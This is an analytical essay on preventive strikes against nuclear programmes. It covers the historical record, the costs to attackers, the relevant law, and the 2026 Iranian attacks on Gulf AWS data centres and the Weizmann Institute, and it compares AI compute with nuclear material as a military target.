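The signs that Iran is taking a harder line are mostly statements. In November 2025 an Iranian lawmaker said that leaving the NPT was "on the table" (Iran International). A year later Iran had not left, and it told the IAEA that it was firmly committed to resuming full safeguards once conditions allowed (The New Indian Express, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed*, 2026). Grossi warned in March 2026 that the war might persuade some factions in Tehran that they needed a nuclear weapon for their safety, though he did not report any decision to build one. His warning is plausible,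 since Iran has now been bombed in two campaigns while it had no nuclear weapon to deter them.

### Retaliation and shipping

In June 2025 Iran answered the strikes with missile barrages against Israel, whose air defences stopped many of the missiles (Irish Times, *US intelligence report says strikes on Iran did not destroy two nuclear*, 2025).

The second war spread much further. Iran attacked Israel and American bases across the region, as well as data centres in the Gulf. It also shut the Strait of Hormuz, the waterway between Iran and Oman that had carried about a fifth of the world's oil. The United States responded with a naval blockade of Iranian ports and began escorting tankers. The strait was still dangerous nine months after the war's first strikes. On 29 November Iran's Revolutionary Guards said that two tankers had hit mines there, one carrying more than 2 million barrels of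 crude (The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026)). About 50,000 American troops were in the region that month.

The war raised prices for American consumers, and Trump's Republican Party lost ground in the congressional elections of 3 November. Vice President JD Vance wrote the next day that "the reason we lost is the war", according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026). Trump acknowledged the higher costs but said he would do it again.

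Not all of this should be attributed to the effort to delay an Iranian bomb. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, has given other reasons for the war, including Iran's missiles and drones and his belief that Israel would have attacked anyway and drawn retaliation against American forces. But Trump has repeatedly named the nuclear programme as the main reason. The 2026 strikes did little to the part of the programme that most worried inspectors.

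Talks have not resolved the dispute between the United States and Iran. After a meeting in Switzerland in June 2026, Vance announced that inspectors would return, but Iran's foreign ministry said it would cooperate only within its existing safeguards obligations and its own laws (The Week's *Nuclear inspections, frozen assets, Strait of Hormuz* (2026)). By November the United States wanted a written guarantee that Iran would eliminate its enriched uranium and never resume enrichment, according to Republic World's *‘Risk of Renewed Conflict’*. Araghchi asked what use an agreement would be if war resumed two months later.

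On 12 November Trump said he did not need a deal. Ten days later he said he was inclined to resume strikes after the New Year without one, as JNS's *Trump signals renewed Iran strikes after New Year if no deal reached* (2026) reports. On 1 December Qatar, one of the mediators, said it was still in contact with both sides and hoped to revive the negotiations.

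## What does the full count of attacks show, and what did they cost the attackers?

Reiter notes that American and Israeli officials both cited the raid on Osirak as a success when they considered military action against Iran in late 2004. People remember that raid because it was quick and Israel lost no aircraft. A record of famous cases leaves out many of the raids that missed, as well as those that governments planned but called off.

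### Which programmes draw an attack?

The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps began to assemble a fuller record after Israel bombed Syria's reactor in 2007. As they explain in *Military Strikes against Iran’s Nuclear Facilities* (2012), they looked for every case since 1941 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities, in war or in peacetime. They also included every known case in which a state seriously considered an attack but held back.

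Fuhrmann's survey covers more than a dozen attacks on states without nuclear weapons, but many were repeated raids on the same sites. The attacks involved only six pairs of attacker and target: the Allies against Germany, Iran and Iraq against each other, Israel against Iraq and later Syria, and the United States and its partners against Iraq. The survey also describes at least nine pairs in which a government considered an attack that never took place.

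The second count is less reliable because it depends on judging when talk about an attack became serious consideration, and because many governments keep the relevant records closed. American deliberations are easier to find than Soviet or Israeli ones, so the true number of dropped attacks is probably higher.

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) examined the cases up to 2000 and found that states were more likely to attack a nuclear programme, or seriously consider it, when they had previously been in violent conflict with the target state, when that state had a highly autocratic government, and when the two states' foreign policy interests diverged widely.

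The estimated effect of earlier conflict was 2.845, and a figure above zero means that an attack or serious consideration of one was more likely. The standard error, a measure of uncertainty, was 1.006, which gives a 95% range of roughly 0.9 to 4.8. The direction of the effect is therefore fairly secure, but the estimate of its size is imprecise. In 2020 Fox and colleagues reran Fuhrmann and Kreps's code on the original data and got the same estimate, which confirms the calculation but doesn't test the judgements about which cases to include.

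In 2012 Fuhrmann and Kreps thought an attack on Iran's nuclear programme was less likely than the news coverage suggested, because neither Israel nor the United States had a history of open war with Iran. Israel and Iran first exchanged direct strikes in April 2024 and again that October, and Israel bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. This sequence fits the theory, although Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60% was also growing in those months.

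In an earlier version of the study, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2009) found that neither the risk of retaliation nor the prospect of international condemnation deterred states. Yet Fuhrmann's own survey describes governments that called off attacks for these reasons. This may be because the analysis counts serious consideration of an attack the same way as an attack. If a government drew up a plan and then shelved it for fear of retaliation, that deterrence would hardly show up in the data.

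### Did the attacks delay anything?

In a separate paper, *Attacking the Atom*, Kreps and Fuhrmann (2011) examined the results of 16 attacks between 1942 and 2007. They found that strikes were more useful than sceptics claimed but less useful than supporters claimed. The peacetime attacks delayed the target's programme only modestly. The wartime attacks were less effective because they often missed or the attacker did not know where the important sites were.

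These findings rest on less evidence than 16 attacks would normally provide, because the attacks targeted the programmes of only four countries. Only two of the attacks, at Osirak and al-Kibar, took place in peacetime, and scholars still dispute whether the Osirak raid delayed Iraq at all. The finding of a modest delay therefore depends heavily on the al-Kibar attack in Syria.

Some attackers' aims are also uncertain. Kreps and Fuhrmann counted attacks that were meant to delay a bomb, but Fuhrmann describes Iraq's raids on the Bushehr reactors as part of a wider campaign against economic and industrial targets. If Iraq mainly wanted to deprive Iran of a power station, the raids succeeded, and it makes little sense to call them a failed attempt to stop a bomb.

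*Using Military Force to Prevent Proliferation* (Malin, 2009) shows how much the number of successful attacks depends on the definition of success. Malin, who ran a nuclear policy research group at Harvard, listed nine cases, including the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and judged that the attackers had destroyed their targets in six. But three of those six, the attacks on Germany's heavy water, Osirak and Bushehr, also appear in his list of attacks that failed to eliminate key targets because of poor intelligence. Both lists can be right, because an attacker can destroy the building it aimed at and still miss the most important targets.

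In January 1993 the US Navy punished Iraq for obstructing inspectors by firing cruise missiles at Zaafaraniyah, a plant near Baghdad that had survived the Gulf War largely intact. Fuhrmann writes that the strike significantly curtailed Iraq's work on electromagnetic enrichment, but Reiter (2006), in *Preventive War and Its Alternatives*, describes the programme as dormant by then. Reiter's description is the better guide to how much the strike delayed Iraq, since Saddam had ended the nuclear programme after 1991. Iraq lost equipment it might have wanted later, but it had no active project for the strike to delay.

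Reiter concludes that limited strikes on nuclear, chemical and biological programmes have mostly failed to delay them. One reason he gives is that attackers often hit programmes that were not close to producing a weapon, because they misjudged how far the work had got. In 1998, for example, American missiles hit a factory in Sudan on quite weak evidence that it was making chemical weapons. Intelligence agencies have also underestimated a programme's progress. In July 1949 the CIA did not expect a Soviet bomb until mid-1951, but the Soviet Union tested one the next month.

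His other reason is that targeted states learn from earlier attacks. After Osirak, states with secret programmes put buildings underground, duplicated them and hid their locations. The coalition made nearly 1,000 air and missile attacks on Iraq's nuclear, chemical and biological sites in 1991 and generally hit what it aimed at. But the US General Accounting Office concluded that the campaign had "hit only a tiny fraction of the nuclear targets", because planners did not know about the rest.

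Reiter and *Attacking the Atom* disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Both find that wartime bombing achieved little, and they differ mainly over Osirak. Reiter was also writing in 2006, a year before the al-Kibar raid, which is the strongest counterexample to his conclusion.

Fuhrmann and Kreps identify several conditions behind the successful attacks. The target had concentrated its work in one place, and the attacker knew where. The target also lacked the trained people to rebuild by itself and depended on foreign suppliers, who might refuse to help again once a raid had drawn attention to the programme. None of this was true of Iran in 2012. Fuhrmann and Kreps expected Iran to replace any destroyed plant fairly quickly, but it has not visibly done so since the strikes of 2025. Their warning about secret sites looks more accurate, given that inspectors still cannot locate the enrichment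 plant at Isfahan.

### Attacks that governments called off

**The United States and China, 1963–64.** President Kennedy feared that a Chinese bomb would make China more aggressive. According to Fuhrmann, Kennedy's officials considered sending saboteurs from Taiwan and using small nuclear weapons against China's nuclear plants. In July 1963 Kennedy had his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, sound out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, about stopping China, but Khrushchev showed no interest.

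A State Department study of April 1964 advised against striking China's nuclear plants. It argued that a few Chinese bombs would not change the balance of power much, that the United States might not have found all the plants, and that China could rebuild within a few years. In September President Johnson and his advisers decided they would rather let China test than attack it unprovoked. China tested its first bomb on 16 October. Reiter records that the CIA had put the test six to eight months away just the day before. American analysts had also expected a plutonium bomb, but the fallout showed that China had used uranium. An attack planned around plutonium might well have missed the material used in the first bomb.

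**The Soviet Union and China, 1969.** Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border in March 1969. In August, a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official over lunch how the United States would react to a Soviet attack on China's nuclear sites. American officials discouraged the idea and said publicly that a war between the Soviet Union and China would deeply concern them.

By then China had tested a hydrogen bomb and could have retaliated, though only with a few weapons. It could also have drawn the Soviet army into a long ground war. The Soviet prime minister met his Chinese counterpart at Beijing airport in September, and border talks began the next month. Historians disagree about whether the Soviet leadership meant to strike or only to frighten China into negotiating. If the threat was a bluff, it succeeded in bringing China to negotiate, but it did not limit China's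 arsenal.

**India and Pakistan, 1982–87.** Pakistan was enriching uranium for a bomb at its Kahuta plant, near Islamabad. Fuhrmann writes that Indira Gandhi considered a joint attack with Israel on the plant in 1982 and 1984, as did her son Rajiv in 1986–87. Indira Gandhi approved a plan, then called it off at the last minute. The accounts come mostly from journalists and people with access to retired officials, so the details of Israel's role are uncertain.

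India held back partly because it feared that other countries would condemn it, but fear of retaliation was probably a stronger reason. In 1984, Pakistani officials considered attacking Indian nuclear installations, and India's main nuclear research centre is on the edge of Mumbai. If India had destroyed Kahuta, it could have faced a war that scattered radioactive material near millions of its own people.

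**The United States and North Korea, 1994.** In 1992 inspectors found inconsistencies in North Korea's account of its plutonium. The IAEA pressed for special inspections in early 1993, and North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT. In spring 1994 it removed spent fuel containing enough plutonium for several bombs from its reactor at Yongbyon. William Perry, the defence secretary, later wrote that the US government had been "prepared to risk a war to stop it". The Pentagon drew up a plan to strike the site.

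Military commanders told President Clinton that a full war could cause 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean military casualties in its first 90 days. North Korean artillery could reach Seoul without warning. Reiter reports that the US Air Force had already opposed a strike in 1993 because important parts of the programme might be hidden. Former president Jimmy Carter then flew to Pyongyang and opened the way to the Agreed Framework of October 1994. North Korea stopped producing plutonium at Yongbyon for eight years, under inspection, in exchange for fuel oil and a promise of new reactors. It secretly began work on enrichment during that time and first tested a bomb in 2006.

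### What the dropped attacks change

None of the four countries whose programmes appear in *Attacking the Atom* has built a nuclear weapon. Fuhrmann's survey lists six other countries that somebody considered attacking but nobody hit, and all six built nuclear weapons: China, Pakistan, India, North Korea, Israel and South Africa. Iraq did fire missiles at Israel's Dimona reactor in 1991, but they missed, and Israel had long had nuclear weapons by then.

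The two groups differed before anyone decided whether to strike, so comparing them doesn't show that bombing works. Attackers avoided countries that could retaliate, had powerful allies or had already spread out their work. Those countries also had the best chance of completing a bomb. China and India were large states with many scientists, and some of the six already had weapons when rivals considered attacking them. Of the four that were attacked, Germany had already given up on a bomb, and Iraq stopped only after a lost war and years of inspections.

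The same selection affects estimates of how much attackers suffer. Israel suffered little for bombing Osirak and al-Kibar because it chose targets that could not easily hit back. The average harm to attackers in past strikes is a poor guide to what would have followed an attack on Yongbyon, which nobody bombed because of the likely consequences. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten states have bomb programmes and that striking any of six of them would start a war. If attackers choose only from the other four, no strike on record will have caused a war, even though striking most of the ten would.

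Leaving out the dropped cases also hides how programmes develop without an attack. In the 1970s the Soviet Union asked the United States to help it attack South Africa's enrichment plant, but the United States declined. South Africa went on to build six bombs, then dismantled them around the end of the Cold War for its own reasons. In North Korea, the deal stopped plutonium production for longer than most estimates of the delay from any single raid. Claims that a strike delayed a programme need to be compared with outcomes like these, as well as with the worst case the attacker feared.

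But restraint can also do harm, which is easy to overlook. North Korea now has dozens of warheads by most outside estimates, and A. Q. Khan later passed Pakistani centrifuge technology to Iran and North Korea. A successful strike on Kahuta in 1982 might have prevented some of this, but it might equally have started a war and left Pakistan more determined to rebuild.

### Condemnation after Osirak, silence after al-Kibar

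On 19 June 1981, 12 days after the Osirak raid, the UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 487. The Council strongly condemned the attack as a "clear violation" of the UN Charter and called it a serious threat to the whole safeguards system. It recognised Iraq's right to develop nuclear technology for peaceful purposes and said Iraq was entitled to "appropriate redress". It also asked Israel to put its nuclear facilities under safeguards. Israel neither provided redress nor accepted the safeguards. The United States had voted for the resolution after making sure that it contained no sanctions.

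Washington also held back a delivery of F-16s, the type Israel had used in the raid, but released them after about two months. The IAEA's director general, Sigvard Eklund, called the raid "also an attack on the Agency's safeguards". The agency's General Conference, the yearly meeting of all its members, suspended technical assistance to Israel in 1981 and voted a year later to reject the Israeli delegation's credentials. The American delegation walked out, and the United States suspended its participation in the agency until early 1983. For some months, the dispute did more damage to the IAEA than to Israel.

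In 2007 President George W. Bush expected a similar reaction to an attack on Syria. Israel's prime minister had asked him to bomb the al-Kibar reactor, and Bush recalled in his memoirs that the air force could have done it easily. He refused because hitting a sovereign country without warning or explanation "would create severe blowback". Israel then carried out the attack, and very little blowback followed. The Security Council did not condemn the raid, and most Arab governments kept quiet, though Mohamed ElBaradei, who then led the IAEA, criticised Israel for bombing first instead of telling his inspectors about the site.

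Fuhrmann reports that some observers concluded other governments were secretly pleased. There are also simpler reasons. Syria denied losing a reactor, so it could hardly demand redress. It had also hidden the site from inspectors, whereas Iraq had declared Osirak.

The reaction to the strikes of June 2025 suggests that the attacker's identity matters as well. The Security Council passed no resolution condemning them, and the United States could have vetoed one. At the IAEA General Conference that September, Iran proposed a resolution against attacks on nuclear facilities, then withdrew it at the last minute under American pressure. The conference had adopted similar non-binding resolutions in 1985 and 1990, which described an armed attack on peaceful nuclear facilities as a violation of international law.

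Condemnation has therefore done attackers little harm, and they have usually lost few lives and aircraft in limited raids. Malin rates the burden on the attacker as low for limited strikes and high for overthrowing a government, but warns that limited strikes can lead to an attempt to overthrow the government. Iraq is the clearest example. The United States bombed Iraq's nuclear sites in 1991, struck the country again in 1993 and 1998, and invaded in 2003 to remove weapons programmes that no longer existed. Reiter puts the cost of wars to change regimes in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A much larger war also followed the strikes on Iran in June 2025. Most of an attacker's eventual losses and spending may therefore come after the first raid.

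### What the law protects

The UN Charter forbids force against other states except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authority. Many lawyers accept that a state may strike first when an attack on it is imminent, but an unfinished reactor is years away from producing a weapon. Kreps and Fuhrmann point out that the strikes which delayed a programme came well before any nuclear threat was imminent, which is also when they are hardest to justify. A government that waits for a stronger legal case will probably face a programme that is more dispersed and harder to destroy.

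Once a war has begun, Article 56 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, protects dams, dykes and "nuclear electrical generating stations". States may not attack them, even as military targets, if an attack could release dangerous forces and cause severe civilian losses. A power station loses this protection if it regularly gives significant and direct support to military operations and an attack is the only feasible way to end that support.

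The article's wording is much narrower than Fuhrmann's summary of it as a ban on targeting nuclear plants. It does not mention research reactors, enrichment plants or reprocessing plants, so it would not have covered Osirak, Natanz or Fordow. An unfinished power station without fuel, such as Bushehr in the 1980s, has no radioactive core to release. General rules still apply to all these sites, including the duties to spare civilians and to weigh expected civilian harm against the military gain.

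The protocol's membership is also incomplete. The United States and Iran signed it but never ratified it, and Israel did not sign. The three governments most involved in recent strikes on nuclear sites are therefore not bound by Article 56 as a treaty rule, though parts of it may reflect customary law, which binds everyone. Russia and Ukraine are both parties. Dolzikova writes in *Reducing the Coercive Salience of Military Threats Against Civilian Nuclear Infrastructure* that Russia's occupation of Ukrainian nuclear facilities has renewed attention to the risks. Article 56 forbids attacks on a working power station but does not clearly forbid capturing one and stationing troops inside.

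### The promise between India and Pakistan

India and Pakistan are not parties to the protocol either, but they have a broader agreement with each other. On 31 December 1988, a few years after each had considered bombing the other's nuclear sites, they signed a pact not to do so. It came into force in January 1991.

Each country promises not to undertake, encourage or take part in any action, direct or indirect, that aims to damage the other's nuclear installations. This covers sabotage and help to third parties as well as air raids, so it would rule out a repeat of the joint plan with Israel. The promise applies to power and research reactors, fuel factories, enrichment and reprocessing plants, and any other site with nuclear fuel or significant quantities of radioactive material. Unlike Article 56, it has no exception for plants that support military operations.

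On 1 January each year, the two governments exchange lists of the sites the agreement covers, with their latitude and longitude. They do not publish the lists, and the agreement has no inspectors to check them. Each side reportedly left out an enrichment plant in the first exchange, in 1992. A state has a reason to omit a secret site, since the other side could use the list to choose targets if the agreement failed, but omitting the site also gives the other side an excuse to attack it.

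The exchange has continued every year since, through the Kargil war of 1999, the military standoff of 2001–02 and the air strikes of 2019. Neither country is known to have attacked the other's nuclear installations. The agreement is not the only reason. Both countries have had tested weapons since 1998, so bombing an enrichment plant would no longer keep the other side from getting the bomb and could easily provoke a nuclear war.

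The nuclear agreement faced its hardest test in May 2025, when India and Pakistan fought for four days with missiles, drones and aircraft. India hit several air bases, including one at Sargodha, close to the Kirana Hills, where many people believe Pakistan stores nuclear weapons. Rumours spread that India had also struck the hills. An Indian air marshal denied it, and the IAEA said that no nuclear facility in Pakistan had leaked radiation. Two weeks before the fighting, India had suspended the Indus Waters Treaty, a river-sharing agreement in force since 1960. It did not suspend the nuclear agreement, and on 1 January 2026 the two governments exchanged their lists of nuclear facilities for the 35th time.

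## What happened when data centres and research institutes were hit?

No treaty gives data centres the special protection that Article 56 gives nuclear power stations, and no two rivals are known to have promised not to attack each other's data centres, as India and Pakistan did with their nuclear sites. The general laws of war treat a data centre as civilian property unless it makes an effective contribution to military action.

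On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began their second campaign against Iran, Iranian drones damaged three data centres belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), a cloud provider that rents computing power and storage to other companies. According to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*, the Uptime Institute, which specialises in data-centre reliability, called this the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of that size.

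### Two zones out of three

AWS groups its data centres into regions and splits each region into at least three availability zones. Each zone has one or more data centres with their own power, cooling and network connections. The zones are far enough apart that a fire or power cut in one should not affect the others, but close enough to exchange data almost instantly. A customer can run a service in several zones at once, so that if one fails the others take over.

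The design depends on spare capacity. Suppose each of three zones can handle 100 units of work and customers need 200 in total. If one zone fails, the other two can still do everything. If two fail, half the work has to stop or move to another region. Stored data has a similar limit. AWS's main storage service spreads each file across several zones so that it survives the loss of one, but some customers keep data in a single zone and could lose it if that zone is destroyed.

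AWS's first public account of the attack in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) mentioned only "objects that struck the data center, creating sparks and fire", according to 404 Media's *Amazon data centers on fire after Iranian missile strikes on Dubai*. Firefighters cut the power while they put out the fire. The next day AWS confirmed direct strikes on two of its data centres in the UAE. The strikes had damaged the buildings and the power supply, and water from the firefighting had caused more damage. Two of the three zones in AWS's UAE region were out of action. In Bahrain a drone landed near a third data centre, and one zone there lost power.

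Several large Emirati banks reported disruptions, as did payment companies and Careem, a ride-hailing and delivery service. Grafana, whose software monitors other companies' computer systems, reported a complete outage of its UAE service on 2 March. It advised customers to start again with an empty account in another region (*Complete outage in prod-me-central-1*, 2026). But the disruption stayed mostly within the Gulf. AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* contrasts it with earlier AWS software faults, which caused outages around the world.

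On 3 March AWS reported that customers in the UAE could again save new files and retrieve them. Full access to files from before the attack still depended on repairs, according to a copy of the notice kept by IsDown (2026), a service that tracks outages. AWS had found enough working equipment to run part of its storage service, but could not use it to recreate data stuck in the damaged buildings.

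### A day for some customers, permanent loss for others

Careem moved its systems to another region overnight and announced the next day that it had fully restored its services, according to Centrum.cz's *Íránské drony vyřadily datová centra Amazonu*, a Czech news report. After the first zone in Bahrain failed in March, AWS advised all customers there to move to other regions, and most did so before a second zone failed in April and took the whole region offline.

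Customers who waited too long to move their data could no longer do so. MongoDB, a database company, told customers that their Bahrain databases were not running and could not be moved or restored from backups there. In September it marked the incident as resolved, but MongoDB's *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026) explains that the problem was continuing and that the company had done this only to tidy up its status page.

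Six months after the first attack, AWS had restored only five services each in the UAE and Bahrain, and more than 130 were still disrupted in the UAE and 140 in Bahrain, according to *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times. The UAE normally restricts companies from keeping their data abroad, but it had let some do so while AWS made repairs.

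On 15 September AWS acknowledged that some of the data losses were permanent. It had exhausted every option for recovering data that customers had not moved out of Bahrain, where the damage "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand" (Reuters' *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*). In the UAE it could not restore data held only in one of the three zones, and it was still working on the other two, which were also affected. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) also describes the loss as permanent. AWS has not said how much data was lost or whose it was. It promised updates on the UAE within months and on Bahrain in early 2027, so the Bahrain region will probably have been offline for at least nine months.

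Customers recovered faster if they had a copy of their data elsewhere, or time to make one, and could rent replacement computers. This mattered more than how badly the buildings were damaged. In March customers could rent replacements because AWS had room for the Gulf's customers in its regions on other continents. A customer that needed a large share of the world's best chips would have had much more trouble replacing them.

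The attacks hit ordinary commercial cloud sites during an open war. No published report shows that they stopped an AI training run. Data centres built for AI tend to be much larger, and the Wall Street Journal puts their cost at $50 billion or more per gigawatt of power they use.

### The July claim

Iran's Revolutionary Guards said on 21 July that they had destroyed Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain with cruise missiles. TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) found no independent evidence for the claim. Amazon did not comment, and neither Bahrain nor the United States confirmed a strike. Amazon's Bahrain cloud region was already offline, so an outage could not confirm a hit.

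Some later reports treat the July strike as fact. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers* states that cruise missiles struck the site and attributes only the word "destroyed" to Iranian state media. AWS's September statements gave no separate account of July, so they did not settle whether the missiles hit. The confirmed damage in Bahrain, from March and April, is enough to explain the loss of the AWS region there. If missiles did hit in July, they may have slowed rebuilding, but they can have done customers little additional harm.

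### Why Iran attacked data centres

The Guards said they chose the Bahrain site in March because AWS ran work for the American military there. AWS declined to comment. Sean Gorman, a contractor for the US Air Force, said the most sensitive government work stays in data centres inside the United States, but some contractors' data and other non-operational data may have been at the damaged sites. If the Guards were right, the site might have been a lawful target, though Iran would still have had to weigh the military gain against the harm to civilian users such as banks.

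In July, Iran gave a different reason, describing the missile attack as retaliation for an American strike on Darkhovin, a nuclear power station under construction in south-western Iran. By that account, Iran attacked the data centre as a substitute for a nuclear site, and chose it because it was American and within reach.

By then Iran was also threatening technology companies directly. In late March the Guards had published a list of 18 possible targets, including large American firms and G42, an Emirati AI company. In April Iran's armed forces threatened Stargate UAE, an AI data centre that G42 is building in Abu Dhabi with OpenAI, Oracle and other partners. In October the speaker of Iran's parliament, Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, told governments and investors in the region to give "no finance, equity, land, and energy" to AI companies that helped Iran's enemies, or "face our enforcement".

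Iran described the March and July attacks as blows against the American military and retaliation for American strikes. It has not claimed to be slowing anyone's AI development. Ghalibaf's threat comes closer to that, since a company that lost its Gulf funding and electricity would have to build elsewhere. But the threat was meant to make Gulf governments choose between Iran and their American partners, and so far it has not.

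Nobody can separate the consequences Iran faced for these attacks from those of the wider war, because the United States was already bombing Iran before the first drone hit a data centre. The National's *Iran attacks Kuwait in widening escalation* (2026) reports that Iran was still attacking Bahrain and Kuwait in mid-November and that several Arab governments condemned the attacks, but none of the condemnation was about data centres in particular.

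### Did investors leave?

In May 2025 President Trump visited Abu Dhabi for the announcement of an AI campus that would use 5 gigawatts of electricity. Officials said that OpenAI would be its first tenant and would eventually take a fifth of the capacity. In September 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had still not signed a lease and that the deal appeared to have stalled. OpenAI did not respond to the newspaper.

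The war may explain some of the delay but not all of it, because OpenAI evidently did not sign in the nine months between the announcement and the first Iranian strikes. The company does not seem to be leaving the country. It told Reuters that it was making "good progress" with the UAE on infrastructure. In early November it signed several agreements in Abu Dhabi on energy, investment and government use of AI, according to *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026).

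The attacks seem to have had a clearer effect on the campus itself. Six people told Reuters that the UAE was revising its plans, in a review that began soon after Iran started firing at the Gulf states. Four of them said it would now probably build a network of data centres around the country instead of a single site (The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026)). G42 replied that work was progressing as planned and that the details were under continuous review. Construction of the first phase, the $30 billion Stargate UAE, is expected to go ahead. Germany dispersed its rocket programme after the raid on Peenemünde, and Iraq dispersed its nuclear programme after Osirak. The UAE would be dispersing its campus before most of it is built, which should be cheaper than moving a finished one, though Reuters could not establish how the change would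 affect the cost or the timetable.

Elsewhere in the Gulf, most projects continued. EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) counts more than $100 billion of major AI construction and reports no broad stoppages by late October, though insurance had become much more expensive. Microsoft announced in September that it would invest over $10 billion in Gulf technology by 2030, $2 billion of it new. An Oracle executive says in The National's *Oracle opening more data centres in UAE and Saudi Arabia* (2026) that the company had opened about two more data centres in those countries in six months and planned others. In July the United States let G42 and its cloud company buy advanced American chips without export licences until April 2027 (EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war*, 2026), so the war did not make the US government more reluctant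 to have American chips in the Gulf.

Doug Madory, an internet analyst, compared the data centres to ships in the Strait of Hormuz and told the Wall Street Journal that "if you hit two, you scare the others off". The record up to November does not support this, but it mostly covers projects that companies had already paid for or promised. Any deterrent effect would first reduce the number of new projects announced. Tahir Gok, a consultant who works on data centres in the region, told EnterpriseAM that several developers' boards had become more cautious about new investment. At the start of 2026 he had considered the Middle East a couple of steps ahead of Europe in growth, but he now advises waiting. Oracle's customers were going ahead with large strategic projects but postponing routine purchases.

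Continued growth can therefore hide a loss, just as rising output at Natanz made it hard to see how far Stuxnet had set Iran back. Gok also warned against treating the war as the main influence on the Gulf's AI plans. Some of the delays came from a worldwide shortage of equipment, and investors were waiting to see whether the region could attract enough customers.

Oracle reports that customers have begun to ask about another kind of protection, a "digital embassy", which would let a government or company move its cloud system to another country while keeping legal control over it. They could then do what Careem did in March without first asking their own government for an exemption. Banks and some others would still need approval from regulators.

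### The Weizmann Institute

In the early hours of 15 June 2025, two days after Israel began bombing Iran, Iranian missiles hit the Weizmann Institute of Science in Rehovot, one of Israel's leading research centres. They wrecked a building of life-science laboratories and badly damaged a chemistry building still under construction. Nobody on the campus died. The strike damaged several dozen laboratories, and early estimates put the cost at $300 million to $500 million.

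Many Israelis saw the strike as revenge for the killing of Iran's nuclear scientists. The institute had worked with Israel's defence industry, and in 2024 Israeli authorities said they had stopped an Iranian-backed plot to kill a nuclear scientist who worked there. But the destroyed laboratories mostly did biological and medical research, and there is no public sign that their loss slowed an Israeli weapons programme.

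Eldad Tzahor, who studies how to repair damaged hearts, lost tissue samples his group had built up over years. He expected to take about a year to resume full research. Displaced scientists could share colleagues' laboratories and eventually buy new microscopes, but they had to grow or collect lost samples again, and some were irreplaceable. Students of Jacob Hanna, a stem-cell biologist whose laboratory ceiling had collapsed, saved hundreds of frozen mouse and human cell lines by moving them into spare liquid-nitrogen tanks. Hanna had kept the tanks because he had always worried about losing the cells in a war.

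## How does an AI project differ from a nuclear programme as a target?

To save their frozen cells, Hanna's students had to move them to spare tanks. An AI company can protect its model weights much more easily, by keeping identical copies of the file at several sites. A bomb programme can copy its blueprints too, but not its enriched uranium. Destroying a data centre may therefore leave the model trained there intact. Copying can also hurt the owner, because a thief who copies the weights can wipe out the owner's lead without damaging anything.

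### Compute and fissile material

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) compare AI chips with uranium in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They argue that securing uranium allowed states to negotiate treaties and limit the spread of nuclear weapons, and that tracking chips could likewise deny powerful AI to terrorists and small hostile states. The comparison works for scarcity, since few firms can make advanced chips and a large project needs many of them.

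For judging the effect of an attack, a chip is more like a centrifuge than like enriched uranium. Chips and centrifuges both turn out a product over months, and an owner who loses some of them can carry on with the rest. The partly trained model is the equivalent of the uranium, because it builds up as the work goes on. The strikes of June 2025 wrecked Iran's centrifuges but may have left most of its 60% enriched uranium intact. Bombing a data centre would likewise leave the last saved weights intact if the company had a copy elsewhere.

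Chips also age much faster than uranium. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, found that the record for computing power at a single site had doubled every seven months since August 2024. The largest site then had the computing power of about 80,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit, and by June 2025 the record was 300,000. A company that has to replace chips after a year or two will usually get better ones, much as Iran could replace broken IR-1s with IR-2ms after the 2021 blackout.

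No single site holds most of the world's compute. In late 2025, 13 of the largest American data centres had about 15% of it, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). By September 2026 the group's records covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the total (Epoch AI's *AI data centers*), and the rest was in places it had not catalogued. Iran, by contrast, had three enrichment plants known to be running when the bombing began. But a single AI developer may depend on a handful of sites, and an attacker would care more about that developer's compute than about the world's.

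### Data centres and reactors

A reactor is one large object that produces nothing until it is finished. Israel bombed the reactors at Osirak and al-Kibar while they were still under construction. A data-centre campus opens in stages, and some buildings can work while others are damaged or incomplete.

Even so, the largest campuses are enormous. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts the computing equipment at New Carlisle, an Amazon site that Anthropic uses, at about 1,037 megawatts in November 2026, while the city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. By 2028 New Carlisle is due to reach about 1,925 megawatts, and a Microsoft site in Wisconsin about 2,263. Few countries could support many sites like these. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* calculates that 30 gigawatts of AI demand would take about a quarter of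 Japan's generating capacity, half of France's or 90% of Britain's, and predicts that the United States and China would meet that demand more easily.

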